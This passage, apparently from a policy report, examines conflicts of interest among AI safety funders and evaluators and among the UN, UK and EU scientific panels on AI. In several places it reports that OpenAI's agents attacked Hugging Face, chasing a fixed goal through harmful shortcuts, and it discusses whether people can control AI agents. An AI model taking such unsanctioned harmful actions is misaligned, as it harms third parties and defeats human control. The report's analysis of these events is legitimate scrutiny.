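Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, and was a non-voting observer on its board. In 2025 he and Tuna moved their stake, then worth about $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle that would reinvest the returns, as Coacci (2025) reports in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*. The Examiner says they wanted to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The investment was worth billions by the time Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, according to a New York Times article that Matrice Jacobine (2026) quotes in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

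After the transfer, the couple can no longer spend the gains on themselves, but the charity that now owns the shares will have more to give away if Anthropic does well. In 2025 the holding was about 2.5% of a fortune of some $20 billion, small enough for a donor to ignore, but it is now a much larger share.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to list their financial interests, relatives, close friends and former employers, and the legal team can make them step aside. The public summary of the policy does not mention donors' holdings.

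Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI risk, invested in Anthropic and DeepMind because he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". He now thinks that plan failed, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had invested heavily in AI companies while his philanthropic initiative indirectly paid some White House science staff, as Winters (2022) describes in *Playing Both Sides*. Another Schmidt philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, supports METR.

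Much larger donations are coming. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Employees may also donate large sums, though many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The OpenAI Foundation is already a major donor, and its 26% stake in OpenAI makes up most of its assets, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The foundation also has formal authority over the company, so its grants to outside assessors would come from a body that helps govern what they assess.

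Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on that policy, has observed that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the non-profits that might review the company. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, which reports his remarks, found that METR restricts such gifts but that the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on them. Transformer discloses that it gets most of its own funding from Coefficient.

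TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* also points out that if AI shares fall sharply, the budget for outside scrutiny will shrink, perhaps just when companies are cutting corners to survive. Donors' stakes probably have little effect on any single assessment, because one critical report will rarely do much to the value of a trillion-dollar company. A campaign to halt AI development threatens that value more directly. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which campaigns for such a halt, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests.

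### Election money

AI companies and their investors have also begun to spend heavily on elections. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are among the backers of Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. One of its committees spent more than $4.4 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator and congressional candidate who supports AI safety rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour such rules, including Bores.

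An advisory body can be nonpartisan in the legal sense and still look as if it has taken a side. If attack advertisements target a safety rule that a charity recommended two years earlier, the charity cannot defend the candidate who proposed it, because charities may not take part in election campaigns. The dispute over such rules doesn't follow party lines neatly, since Leading the Future has said it will support both Democrats and Republicans.

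Donations from Anthropic's staff would make this worse. Transformer quotes a commenter who warned that opponents could easily portray the recipients as "something like a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders". Lawmakers may also become warier of the advice itself. *The Influence Machine* relays a third-hand claim from unnamed contacts that advisers in Washington are telling members of Congress to avoid pro-safety positions.

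### Whether a charity in the middle removes the tie

In an article of 28 November 2026, Bak-Coleman maps the connections between AI companies, charities linked to effective altruism and the members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good with each donation, has treated AI as a major risk for more than a decade. In Bak-Coleman's summary, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators.

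He then asks whether placing a charity between the investor and the evaluator removes the investor's influence. He uses the test in METR's own conflict policy, under which staff should consider whether full disclosure would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment". He asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with BP and Shell as the companies, a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" and evaluators called "Cleaner Futures". He anticipates the objection that some donors have given their stakes to charity, and replies that he is concerned with the structure and how the public sees it, whatever any individual intends.

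The comparison accurately describes how the funding looks and exposes a real gap, since AEF-1 does not cover donors' stakes, but it is less useful for predicting the direction of any bias. A charity funded by BP would want BP to look clean. Moskovitz's money, however, came mainly from Facebook, and his AI investment was in Anthropic, one of several competing companies. Redwood Research, a non-profit that received a $36 million grant from Coefficient, helped investigate the attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face. If the Anthropic stake had biased Redwood, it would have made Redwood harsher on OpenAI. A regulator should therefore check for bias against a donor's competitors as well as for leniency.

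Bak-Coleman's map also shows a former job, a small grant and a dominant donor all simply as connections, although these ties give the other party very different amounts of power. He says that the map is not exhaustive, that he relied heavily on AI to build it, and that he would welcome corrections.

### The case for accepting the money

Moskovitz and Tuna say they invested in Anthropic to promote safety, and Moskovitz has publicly worried that the company and the industry are moving too fast. An investor who cared only about the share price would have had little reason to voice that worry before a record stock offering.

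Intermediaries also separate the donors from the work. Coefficient's staff recommend the grants, Matheny decided how RAND spent its gifts, and congressional offices direct Horizon's fellows. Each intermediary makes it harder for a donor to order a particular conclusion, but does less to stop grantees from guessing what would please the donor, especially if they will need another grant in two years.

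Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, argues that nobody else was going to fund this work. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), he said that Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support" and that government institutes have had trouble keeping staff. He also rejected the idea that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation". Berger is probably right about the shortage of money, and imperfectly independent evaluators are better than none. But this is a reason to take the money, and it gives a regulator no extra reason to trust the results. His argument is also weaker in 2026, when METR can raise $71 million in six months, than it was when almost nobody else would fund the work.

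### Financial interest and shared ideology

Cruz's letter shows how easily critics mix different charges. He alleges a financial interest by calling Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, which is wrong, since its money came mostly from the Facebook fortune. He alleges ideological bias when he complains of "woke" safety standards, and party loyalty when he adds that leaders of the organisations involved were funding Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. The critics in Politico's reporting had almost the opposite fear to Cruz's, that a focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would restrain the companies now.

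To support a charge of financial interest, a critic would need to show that donors' shareholdings affect advice or grants. For example, evaluators funded by an Anthropic shareholder might judge the company more gently than other evaluators who saw the same evidence. A funder might drop grantees after they criticised the company, or change its policy views after investing. Elmore's complaint could support the charge if Coefficient's records showed that it rejected her group to protect Anthropic, rather than because it doubted the group's methods.

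The timing counts against a purely financial explanation. Open Philanthropy was funding work on AI risk before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and it began funding CSET two years before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic. Owning the shares may still have made some of the earlier beliefs about AI risk harder to give up.

A critic looking for evidence of shared ideology could examine whether a funder supports researchers who reject its view of AI, whether its grantees publish results that undercut that view, and which risks nobody is paid to study. Part of this case is already strong. Transformer observes that many evaluators share a worldview with Anthropic's employees, and Coefficient has admitted that it holds "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots. The sceptics among Horizon's fellows are evidence against a shared ideology.

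A shared belief may be correct, and the incidents of 2026 have made worries about AI agents look more reasonable than they did when Politico wrote about them. The financial interest and the shared outlook need different remedies. Moskovitz's charity could sell its Anthropic shares, which would deal with the financial interest but leave the same people choosing the same kinds of grantees. Reducing the influence of the shared outlook would take funders and reviewers who disagree with Coefficient about AI, and donations from Anthropic's staff are unlikely to bring in many such people.

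## Two international scientific panels: the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

Governments can also pay for scientific advice and choose the advisers, which reduces the need for company fees and private donations. Two international panels largely work this way. The International AI Safety Report, which the UK commissioned in 2023, reviews research on advanced AI and its risks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations General Assembly created in 2025, also covers AI's benefits. Neither panel tests models, so both depend on evidence from companies, evaluators and academics. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the first panel and now co-chairs the second.

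### How the UK set up the International AI Safety Report

The UK announced the Report in November 2023 at its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It chose Bengio as chair. He was a joint winner of the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. The second followed in February 2026. That month, a speaker in the House of Lords described it as "guided by 100 experts from 30 different countries", according to Westminster Brief.

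Governments take part through an expert advisory panel. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a notice about the panel and its procedures, the advisers are nominated by the 30 countries invited to the summit, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries). Some governments nominated professors, but many chose officials. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list of July 2025 includes a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce, an adviser at the European AI Office and the chief scientific adviser of the British technology ministry. Japan nominated a company executive, the chief technology officer of Sony.

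The advisers comment on the Report's content and promote its findings in their own countries. These duties may conflict, because an official who must promote a report has a reason to want one their government can accept.

Under the project's written principles, the Report should acknowledge and explain disagreements among experts. The contributors should try to reach a consensus, but the Report can note dissenting views if they fail. According to *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), the advisers only advised, while the chair had authority over the Report's scope and the choice of its writers and senior advisers. A government that disliked a passage could therefore argue with Bengio but had no veto. This protects the text from the 30 governments, but it makes the UK's choice of chair very important.

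### The contract with Mila and the grant to LawZero

In April 2025 the UK government gave notice that it would award £720,000 without competition to Mila, a Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. The first reason in the notice, as quoted by the governance writer Kahl, was "the unique relationship with Yoshua Bengio as chair of the Report". Bengio needed research and writing staff under his own direction, and Mila could hire them.

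This is a sensible practical reason. Staff at another institute would have had their own managers, and a competition would have been a formality if only Mila could meet the main requirement. But the government created that requirement when it appointed Bengio, so its choice of chair determined who received the contract.

British law requires public bodies to assess conflicts of interest before they award such contracts, and the government did so. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would publish the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that the assessment had taken place. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the assessment covered Bengio's other British roles or only the contract itself.

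One of those roles was on the expert advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. Bengio joined the board in July 2025. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million from government, industry and philanthropic partners and was supporting 60 projects. He leads one of these projects at LawZero, another non-profit he founded.

A second question in the House of Lords, in October 2026, revealed that LawZero's grant is worth up to £697,756 over 21 months and pays for staff and overheads. The money goes to the organisation, and the advisory board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". If the fund spent its whole £27 million on the 60 projects, the average grant would be £450,000. LawZero's maximum is about one and a half times that.

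The answer deals with the most obvious suspicion, that Bengio helped award a grant to his own organisation. It does not address the part of the question about which interests board members had declared and whether any had stepped aside. Kahl also points out that a board can influence who wins by shaping a programme's priorities, even if it does not choose the winners. The government announced the board on the same day as the first call for proposals, so Bengio could have influenced the call only if officials consulted him beforehand. The public record does not show whether they did.

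Kahl presents these as questions for the institutions and makes no allegation against Bengio. He mainly argues that a procurement office can check a contract and a grant panel can check an application, each following its own rules, without anyone examining how one person's roles affect one another. He asks each institution to consider an expert's other roles when they are relevant to the work it is giving that expert, but he doesn't want a global supervisor of expert appointments.

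The combined roles matter even if every contract was fair. A report that finds too little research on controlling AI strengthens the case for funding such research, the kind LawZero does. Bengio may well be right about the shortage, and many scientists without a grant at stake agree with him. Still, the government should be able to show that it considered the connection, and it could easily have started by publishing a summary of its conflict assessment.

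### How the UN chose forty experts

The General Assembly created the UN panel by consensus on 26 August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel must write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military, and can publish shorter "thematic briefs" on subjects it chooses. It presents the annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all UN member states.

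More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN panel during an open call in September and October 2025. According to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, three UN bodies reviewed the applicants: the telecommunications agency (ITU), the education and science agency (UNESCO) and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 people for three-year terms. The criteria were expertise, a mix of disciplines, and balance by region and gender, with "due consideration" for candidates nominated by governments. No country could have more than two members.

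Kahl considers the process a good example of conflict management. The UN assessed candidates' declarations of interest before nominating them and, where necessary, agreed on measures such as recusal. But with about 65 applicants for each seat, the reviewers could have assembled many different panels that met the criteria, some much more worried about advanced AI than others.

The General Assembly normally makes such appointments without a vote, but the United States requested one. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports that the Assembly approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, that the United States and Paraguay voted against it, and that Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the Inquirer, the US also objected to "the nontransparent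 way" the UN had chosen the members and to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

Ukraine supported the panel but made a narrower complaint. It said the Russian member had a potential conflict of interest because he had close links to Russian institutions and helped manage a leading state-owned bank. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists the member, Andrei Neznamov, as managing director of "Human-Centric AI" at the bank, Sberbank, and as chair of Russia's national commission on AI ethics. These roles make Ukraine's concern about his ties reasonable.

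Because governments voted on the whole list, Ukraine could not reject Neznamov without also withholding its support from the other 39 members. A single vote prevents governments from removing individual scientists they dislike, or anyone with a serious conflict of interest. That leaves the UN to catch such conflicts when it reviews declarations in private.

### Overlap between the two panels

The UN panel's members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs at their first meeting on 3 March 2026. Bengio's last documented term as chair of the International AI Safety Report ran until 31 March, and Kahl found no record of a renewal. Bengio also sits on the EU's scientific panel on AI and chairs the group that advises Canada's AI safety institute.

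The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, recommended keeping a scientist-led report on advanced AI separate from the UN's broader assessments because it thought that putting one organisation in charge of both could compromise the report's speed, focus and independence. Governments created two separate bodies, but the bodies share several people besides Bengio. Amandeep Gill, a UN under-secretary-general, is on the 2025 list as the UN's adviser to the International AI Safety Report and also coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. Balaraman Ravindran is India's adviser to the Report and a member of the UN panel. Mila says that several members of its community contributed to the UN panel's first report.

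A regulator who finds the same warning in both publications should therefore treat the two warnings as only partly independent. They still count as more than one opinion because the UN panel includes 39 people besides Bengio, many of whom work on subjects such as health, children's rights or African languages, and they had to agree on a text.

The overlap probably comes from a shortage of people whom many governments trust. Kahl suggests that Bengio may also keep receiving invitations partly because earlier ones made him well known, a pattern sociologists call the Matthew effect, but says that outsiders cannot distinguish this from several independent judgements that he was the best candidate.

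### Technology company employees on the UN panel

During the negotiations that created the UN panel, governments widely agreed that it needed protection from large technology companies. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke doubts that the panel will get enough protection, because four of its 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies. They are Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft and Silvio Savarese, the chief scientist of Salesforce.

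The panel benefits from members who know how these companies work. Nickel, for instance, leads research at Meta on the alignment and governance of the most capable models. Every member serves in a personal capacity and has promised not to take instructions from a government or anyone else. But an employee can favour their employer, or be too hard on its competitors, without being instructed to.

Before the UN settled on its design, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed one advisory council for companies and another for civil society. It also proposed letting up to three experts with industry ties join each working group. This would have given the panel access to industry knowledge while making clear which advice came from companies. The UN instead appointed company employees as full members of the panel.

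The UN does have a body that openly represents executives. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, co-chairs the AI for Good Global Commission, which ITU convened in July 2026, and Amazon's chief executive is a member, according to Common Dreams. Readers are unlikely to mistake the commission's statements for independent science. But Salesforce's chief scientist sits on the UN's scientific panel, and ITU helped review candidates for that panel.

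### The UN panel's donors and secretariat

The UN panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. In it, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropic fund, for money and help in kind, and says it could not have done its work without them.

A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a detailed criticism, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They object that the report names the donors but gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate money from help in kind. They also found no declarations of individual members' interests. They say these gaps are not evidence of capture. They complain that the public has to trust the panel because its members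 are scientists, whereas climate scientists had to earn trust through transparency.

As with METR's donor list, readers can't tell from the names alone whether one donor pays for nearly everything. Spain is especially visible because it also helped lead the negotiations that created the panel and offered to host its first in-person meeting. Three wealthy governments and a fund built on technology wealth are awkward sponsors for a panel that warns about the concentration of AI in a few rich countries and companies. Tucker and colleagues recommend pooled funding, so that no government's money is tied to a particular output.

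The critics have ties of their own. Virginia Dignum belonged to the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and *Tech Policy Press*, which published the article, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. The article discloses both ties. Neither gives the critics an obvious reason to attack the panel, and one might have encouraged them to soften their criticism.

They also want a firmer separation between the scientists and the secretariat, which the UN's digital office coordinates. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes that governments had not wanted that office to coordinate the secretariat. UN agencies compete for money and responsibilities, and governments feared that some would steer the panel toward their own interests. They preferred to draw on several agencies and to limit the UN to administrative support.

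The secretariat includes staff from several agencies, but the digital office leads it and has two people assigned to its fundraising and logistics. Three people from the United Nations University helped the panel draft and edit its report. They answered to the panel on content and to the university on administration, but also had to share their drafts with the secretariat.

This gives the digital office an early view of the text but no formal power over it. The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings. The critics also complain that the report neglects existing rules, including UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, even though three of the nine UN officials who served as rapporteurs came from UNESCO. If UN agencies had controlled the text, UNESCO would probably have received more attention.

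### What a consensus of forty people leaves out

The General Assembly asked the panel to describe where scientists disagree as well as where they agree. Tucker and colleagues argue that the report plays down the disagreements. The report presents a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point.

Ressa described the process differently at a press briefing on 1 July. According to the United Nations transcript, she called the report "the minimum we all agree on" and said that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. Her description does not quite fit with the disclaimer, which would be unnecessary if all 40 members agreed on everything. If they did not, readers cannot tell how many members supported a particular sentence.

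With this kind of consensus, a regulator can rely more on the panel's warnings than on its omissions. Employees of Google DeepMind and Meta signed a report which concluded that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous AI do not yet exist. That is stronger evidence than the same statement from a campaign group, because the conclusion does not help their employers. But if the report omits a risk, the evidence may have been weak or a few members may have objected. The International AI Safety Report handles this better, because its written principles allow the text to record a dissenting view.

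On the day of the vote, the UK's representative urged the new members to agree on how they would use evidence and settle differences, and to publish those procedures. The resolution did not include any such procedures, because governments could not agree on them. Oweke explains that the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs had to write the rules themselves. The panel also had little time. It first met in March, and Ressa said the members had written the report in about a month and a half, in time for the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 July.

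Tucker and colleagues raise two further problems that better rules could address. The report warns that companies often assess the safety of their own systems, but it relies heavily on evidence from companies and people close to them, such as benchmark scores, and does not explain how it corrects for this. The panel's task is to review existing research, so it cannot simply replace this evidence with its own. But it could state which findings depend on a company's word, much as METR listed the redactions that affected its conclusions.

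The critics also think that the report gives too much space to the most advanced AI and possible catastrophes, and too little to harm from systems already in wide use. They note that these priorities match the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. They want an explanation of how the panel ranked its subjects, though they do not doubt those members' integrity.

Their description is somewhat one-sided. The summary's discussion of risks begins with child sexual abuse material, deepfakes, and chatbots linked to mental health crises and deaths, and covers catastrophic risks only later. The full report has sections on human rights, inequality between countries, and child safety. The request for an explanation is still fair, because even a balanced list looks arbitrary if nobody knows how the panel chose it.

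### The brief on OpenAI and the report of conflicts

On 21 September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In a press release on the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system. The panel concluded that stopping this incident did not prove that people could reliably control AI agents.

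With this brief, the panel came closer to doing an evaluator's work, because it judged an incident at one named company, whereas an annual review of research affects the whole industry. Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the panel released this one as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were meeting in New York.

Four days later the British newspaper *Byline Times* published an investigation of the panel's own ties. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies the panel assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

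Such an acknowledgement would not necessarily contradict the UN's earlier statements, because its selection process allowed people with conflicts to join if they accepted measures such as recusal. A conflict also does not prove that anyone changed a finding. To judge how serious a tie is, a regulator would need to know which member had it, how much money was involved and whether that member worked on the brief. Any bias could run for or against OpenAI, as it could with other donors who hold stakes in AI companies.

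*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) makes a different criticism of the brief, arguing that the panel treated a company's failure as a technical mystery. It says OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few limits, so the agents predictably took harmful shortcuts. It would hold the company liable under existing law, which doesn't require settling whether AI could escape human control. It also objects to language that attributes motives to the agents, such as the brief's description of agents that "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward.

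The panel addressed the company's conduct. In its press release, it described the "immediate lesson" as the neglect of basic cybersecurity. In its brief, it discussed liability but stressed how hard it is to prove what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care. But the panel said the more serious concern was that training might give agents their own goals, which has long worried Bengio.

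It is hard to say which emphasis would suit OpenAI better. A company might prefer the finding that nobody knows how to control such agents, because the blame then falls on the whole field. But that finding could also lead governments to restrict the technology, which would cost OpenAI far more than a lawsuit over poor security. The disagreement looks more like a difference in outlook among researchers than a result of financial influence.

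### Disclosure at the climate panel, the WHO and the European Medicines Agency

Members of the UN panel do have to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. The critics' complaint is that the public cannot see these declarations. Tucker and colleagues compare the panel with three older institutions:

| Body | How it handles experts' declarations |
|---|---|
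| European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU | Publishes each expert's form in a searchable database |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | Discloses members' interests before meetings and reports |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Keeps individual forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them |

The UN panel's system is closest to the IPCC's, since both keep conflict-of-interest forms private. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to add a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on recusal, and to publish full declarations, as the European Medicines Agency does.

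The right disclosure model depends partly on the task. The IPCC reviews a large body of research, and few of its conclusions could greatly help or harm a single company. The European Medicines Agency's experts assess particular products, so a reader can check whether an expert owns shares in the company whose drug is under review. The UN panel's annual report resembles the IPCC's work, but its brief on OpenAI was closer to the agency's. If the panel keeps judging incidents at named companies, the case for public declarations of interests will become much stronger.

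Making the forms public would deter some good candidates who dislike revealing their finances, but with 2,600 applicants for 40 seats, the UN could do without a few of them. The public learned of the conflicts from a newspaper, *Byline Times*. Its story would have been less damaging if the forms had been public, because the UN could have pointed to the declarations and any recusals that followed.

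Publication alone would leave the conflicts in place. A standing committee could also decide who should stay out of a particular brief. The heart associations' rule for drafting medical guidelines would be useful because it treats a tie to a competitor as relevant. Under that rule, employees of Google DeepMind and Meta could explain how agents work but would not vote on conclusions about OpenAI.

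### Influence from governments

Governments have far more control over the IPCC than over either AI panel. They help choose its questions, review its drafts and approve its summary for policymakers line by line. Tucker and colleagues call this approval the IPCC's sharpest independence problem. Oweke adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. But governments cannot easily dismiss a sentence they have approved.

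The UN's AI panel gave up that benefit for speed and freedom. Governments do not approve its text, and it publishes every year, while the IPCC takes six or seven years to complete a round of assessments. Developing countries had wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating its members. Wealthier countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence and largely got their way.

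Governments still affect the panel in less direct ways. They set its deadline and excluded military AI, a subject on which many states would least welcome independent advice. Some members, including Neznamov and Yutaka Matsuo, also hold public posts to which they will return. Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Japan is also one of the panel's donors.

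There is little sign so far that any government has controlled the content. The preliminary report warns that concentrated AI power could enable "authoritarian capture" and names the United States and China as the countries where that power is concentrated. Members from 37 countries, including those two and Russia, accepted the report. No single government appointed the panel, so a member who offends one still has the backing of many others.

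The panel also avoids pressure by making no recommendations. When a journalist asked why it had not called for an international body to examine new models before release, Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the work and damage the panel's ability to provide evidence. He is probably right, but governments then have to decide how to act on the evidence, and many lack the experts to do so.

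The International AI Safety Report depends more on one government. The UK commissioned it, chose the chair, paid the chair's institute and has its own official among the advisers. A British government that disliked the Report could stop paying for it or find another chair. The written principles would not prevent this, since they cover only what goes into the Report.

Neither arrangement removes industry influence. Governments can nominate company executives, as Japan did, and the UN can appoint company employees. Even a panel of only professors would need evidence from the companies. The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face attack cited METR's investigation, which depended on access to OpenAI's records. The panel has no power to demand such records, and the United States, where OpenAI and most other leading AI companies are based, voted against its appointment.

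## The European Union: a scientific panel and an advisory forum created by law

The European Union's AI Act creates a scientific panel and an advisory forum. The panel advises on general-purpose AI models (models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots), and the forum brings together companies, campaigners and academics. Unlike the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report, the scientific panel can send a formal warning about a model to the AI Office, which then has two weeks to decide what to do. But the AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also chooses the panel's members.

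### Sixty experts chosen by the Commission

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the detailed rules for the scientific panel, which may have up to 60 members. The European Commission fixes the number after consulting the AI Board, where the member states sit. Experts apply through an open call and serve renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must come from EU member states, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. Each of these countries should have at least one member if a qualified candidate applies, and none may have more than three.

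The quotas stop the Commission from filling the panel from one or two countries, but unlike at the UN, governments do not vote on the list. The members recommend a chair and vice-chair from among themselves, and the Commission appoints them.

Panel members are not paid for sitting on the panel. They are paid only for leading a task as rapporteur or contributing to one, and only if the AI Office requested the work. For a warning they prepare on their own initiative, they receive at most travel expenses. Professors with salaries can afford that, but busy members may still put paid requests first.

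The call closed on 14 September 2025, and the Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The European Commission's list of members includes eleven people from outside the EU and its three partner countries, among them Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Most of the 60 members are academics, and the rest come from civil society, independent research groups or bodies linked to the public sector.

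### The bar on company ties

During their term, members may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. (The Act uses "provider" to mean roughly the company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market.) This rule would have kept out the four members of the UN panel who work mainly for large US technology companies.

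Members must also declare any interest that might compromise their independence, or reasonably appear to. The declaration covers close relatives' interests, which Bak-Coleman found missing from the AI Evaluator Forum's checklist. Members must update it when their circumstances change. The Commission publishes the declarations with members' CVs, whereas the UN panel keeps its members' forms private.

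The bar applies only during the term. Someone could leave a developer, join the panel the next week and return to the developer two years later. Brundage, for example, used to work at OpenAI. Readers can at least see past jobs in the published CVs.

The bar also applies to the expert, but not clearly to the expert's employer. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, sits on the panel. Apollo holds the contracts with frontier AI companies, so Hobbhahn presumably satisfies the rule as worded, although his company's income depends partly on the providers the panel watches. His knowledge of how models deceive their testers is a good reason to have him there.

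The regulation requires the panel's secretariat, run jointly by the AI Office and the Commission's research centre, to identify and manage potential conflicts of interest. The Commission can take these conflicts into account when it assigns tasks. The regulation leaves voting to the panel's own rules of procedure and has no rule on whether a conflicted member may vote on a warning about a client.

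A shared outlook among members is harder to manage. The University of Cambridge reports that Ó hÉigeartaigh and two other panel members belong to its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and that two more used to. Five people can't outvote the other 55, but the chair has some influence over who works on what, because the Commission consults the chair before assigning tasks.

### How a qualified alert works

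The panel's formal warning is called a qualified alert. It goes through six steps:

1. The panel needs a reason to suspect one of two things. The first is that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the whole EU. The second is that the model meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", which bring extra duties for its provider. The Act presumes that a model meets them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models on other grounds, such as the number of users.
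2. Members draft the alert, which they may do at any time without a request from the AI Office. It must give the provider's point of contact, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.
3. At least a simple majority of all members must approve it. With 60 members, that means 31 votes.
4. The panel sends the alert and its evidence to the AI Office through a secure channel.
5. The AI Office has two weeks to launch measures or close the alert. It can ask for more information first, and the two weeks do not start until the alert is complete.
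6. If the office launches measures, it must first inform the AI Board. It can then demand documents, evaluate the model or ask the provider to reduce the risk. The secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise on these measures.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

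The AI Office must decide whether to act on an alert from the panel, but it doesn't have to act. Article 90 of the Act, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, says only that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. The panel still has more force than most advisers, because officials can't leave its warnings unread for long. The process also creates a record, so the office would have to explain itself if it closed an alert shortly before an accident.

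But the office does not have to give reasons when it closes an alert. The European Commission's regulation requires them when the office refuses the panel's request for information or a national authority's request for the panel's help. The office must inform the AI Board before it launches measures, but not when it decides against them. The list of documents that the secretariat must publish includes the panel's opinions and recommendations but does not mention alerts by name. Officials could therefore suppress a warning by closing the alert without telling the public or the member states. Requiring written reasons, with a copy to the AI Board, would fix most of this without exposing any company's secrets.

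### What the panel may see

The panel cannot demand documents from a company, but a rapporteur can ask the Commission to do so if at least a third of the panel's members support the request. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the contributors may see the documents, and only for a limited time.

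If the best evidence for an alert came from such a request, only three members would have read it, and the other 57 would have to vote largely on trust. METR's readers faced a similar problem after Anthropic's redactions, though panel members can at least question a colleague who has seen the documents.

The law still gives the panel a route to evidence that METR lacks. Anthropic could decline METR's requests, but a provider that refuses a formal request from the Commission risks a fine. The panel's access therefore depends on the Commission rather than the company, which is an improvement as long as the Commission wants the information.

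### The first enforcement cases

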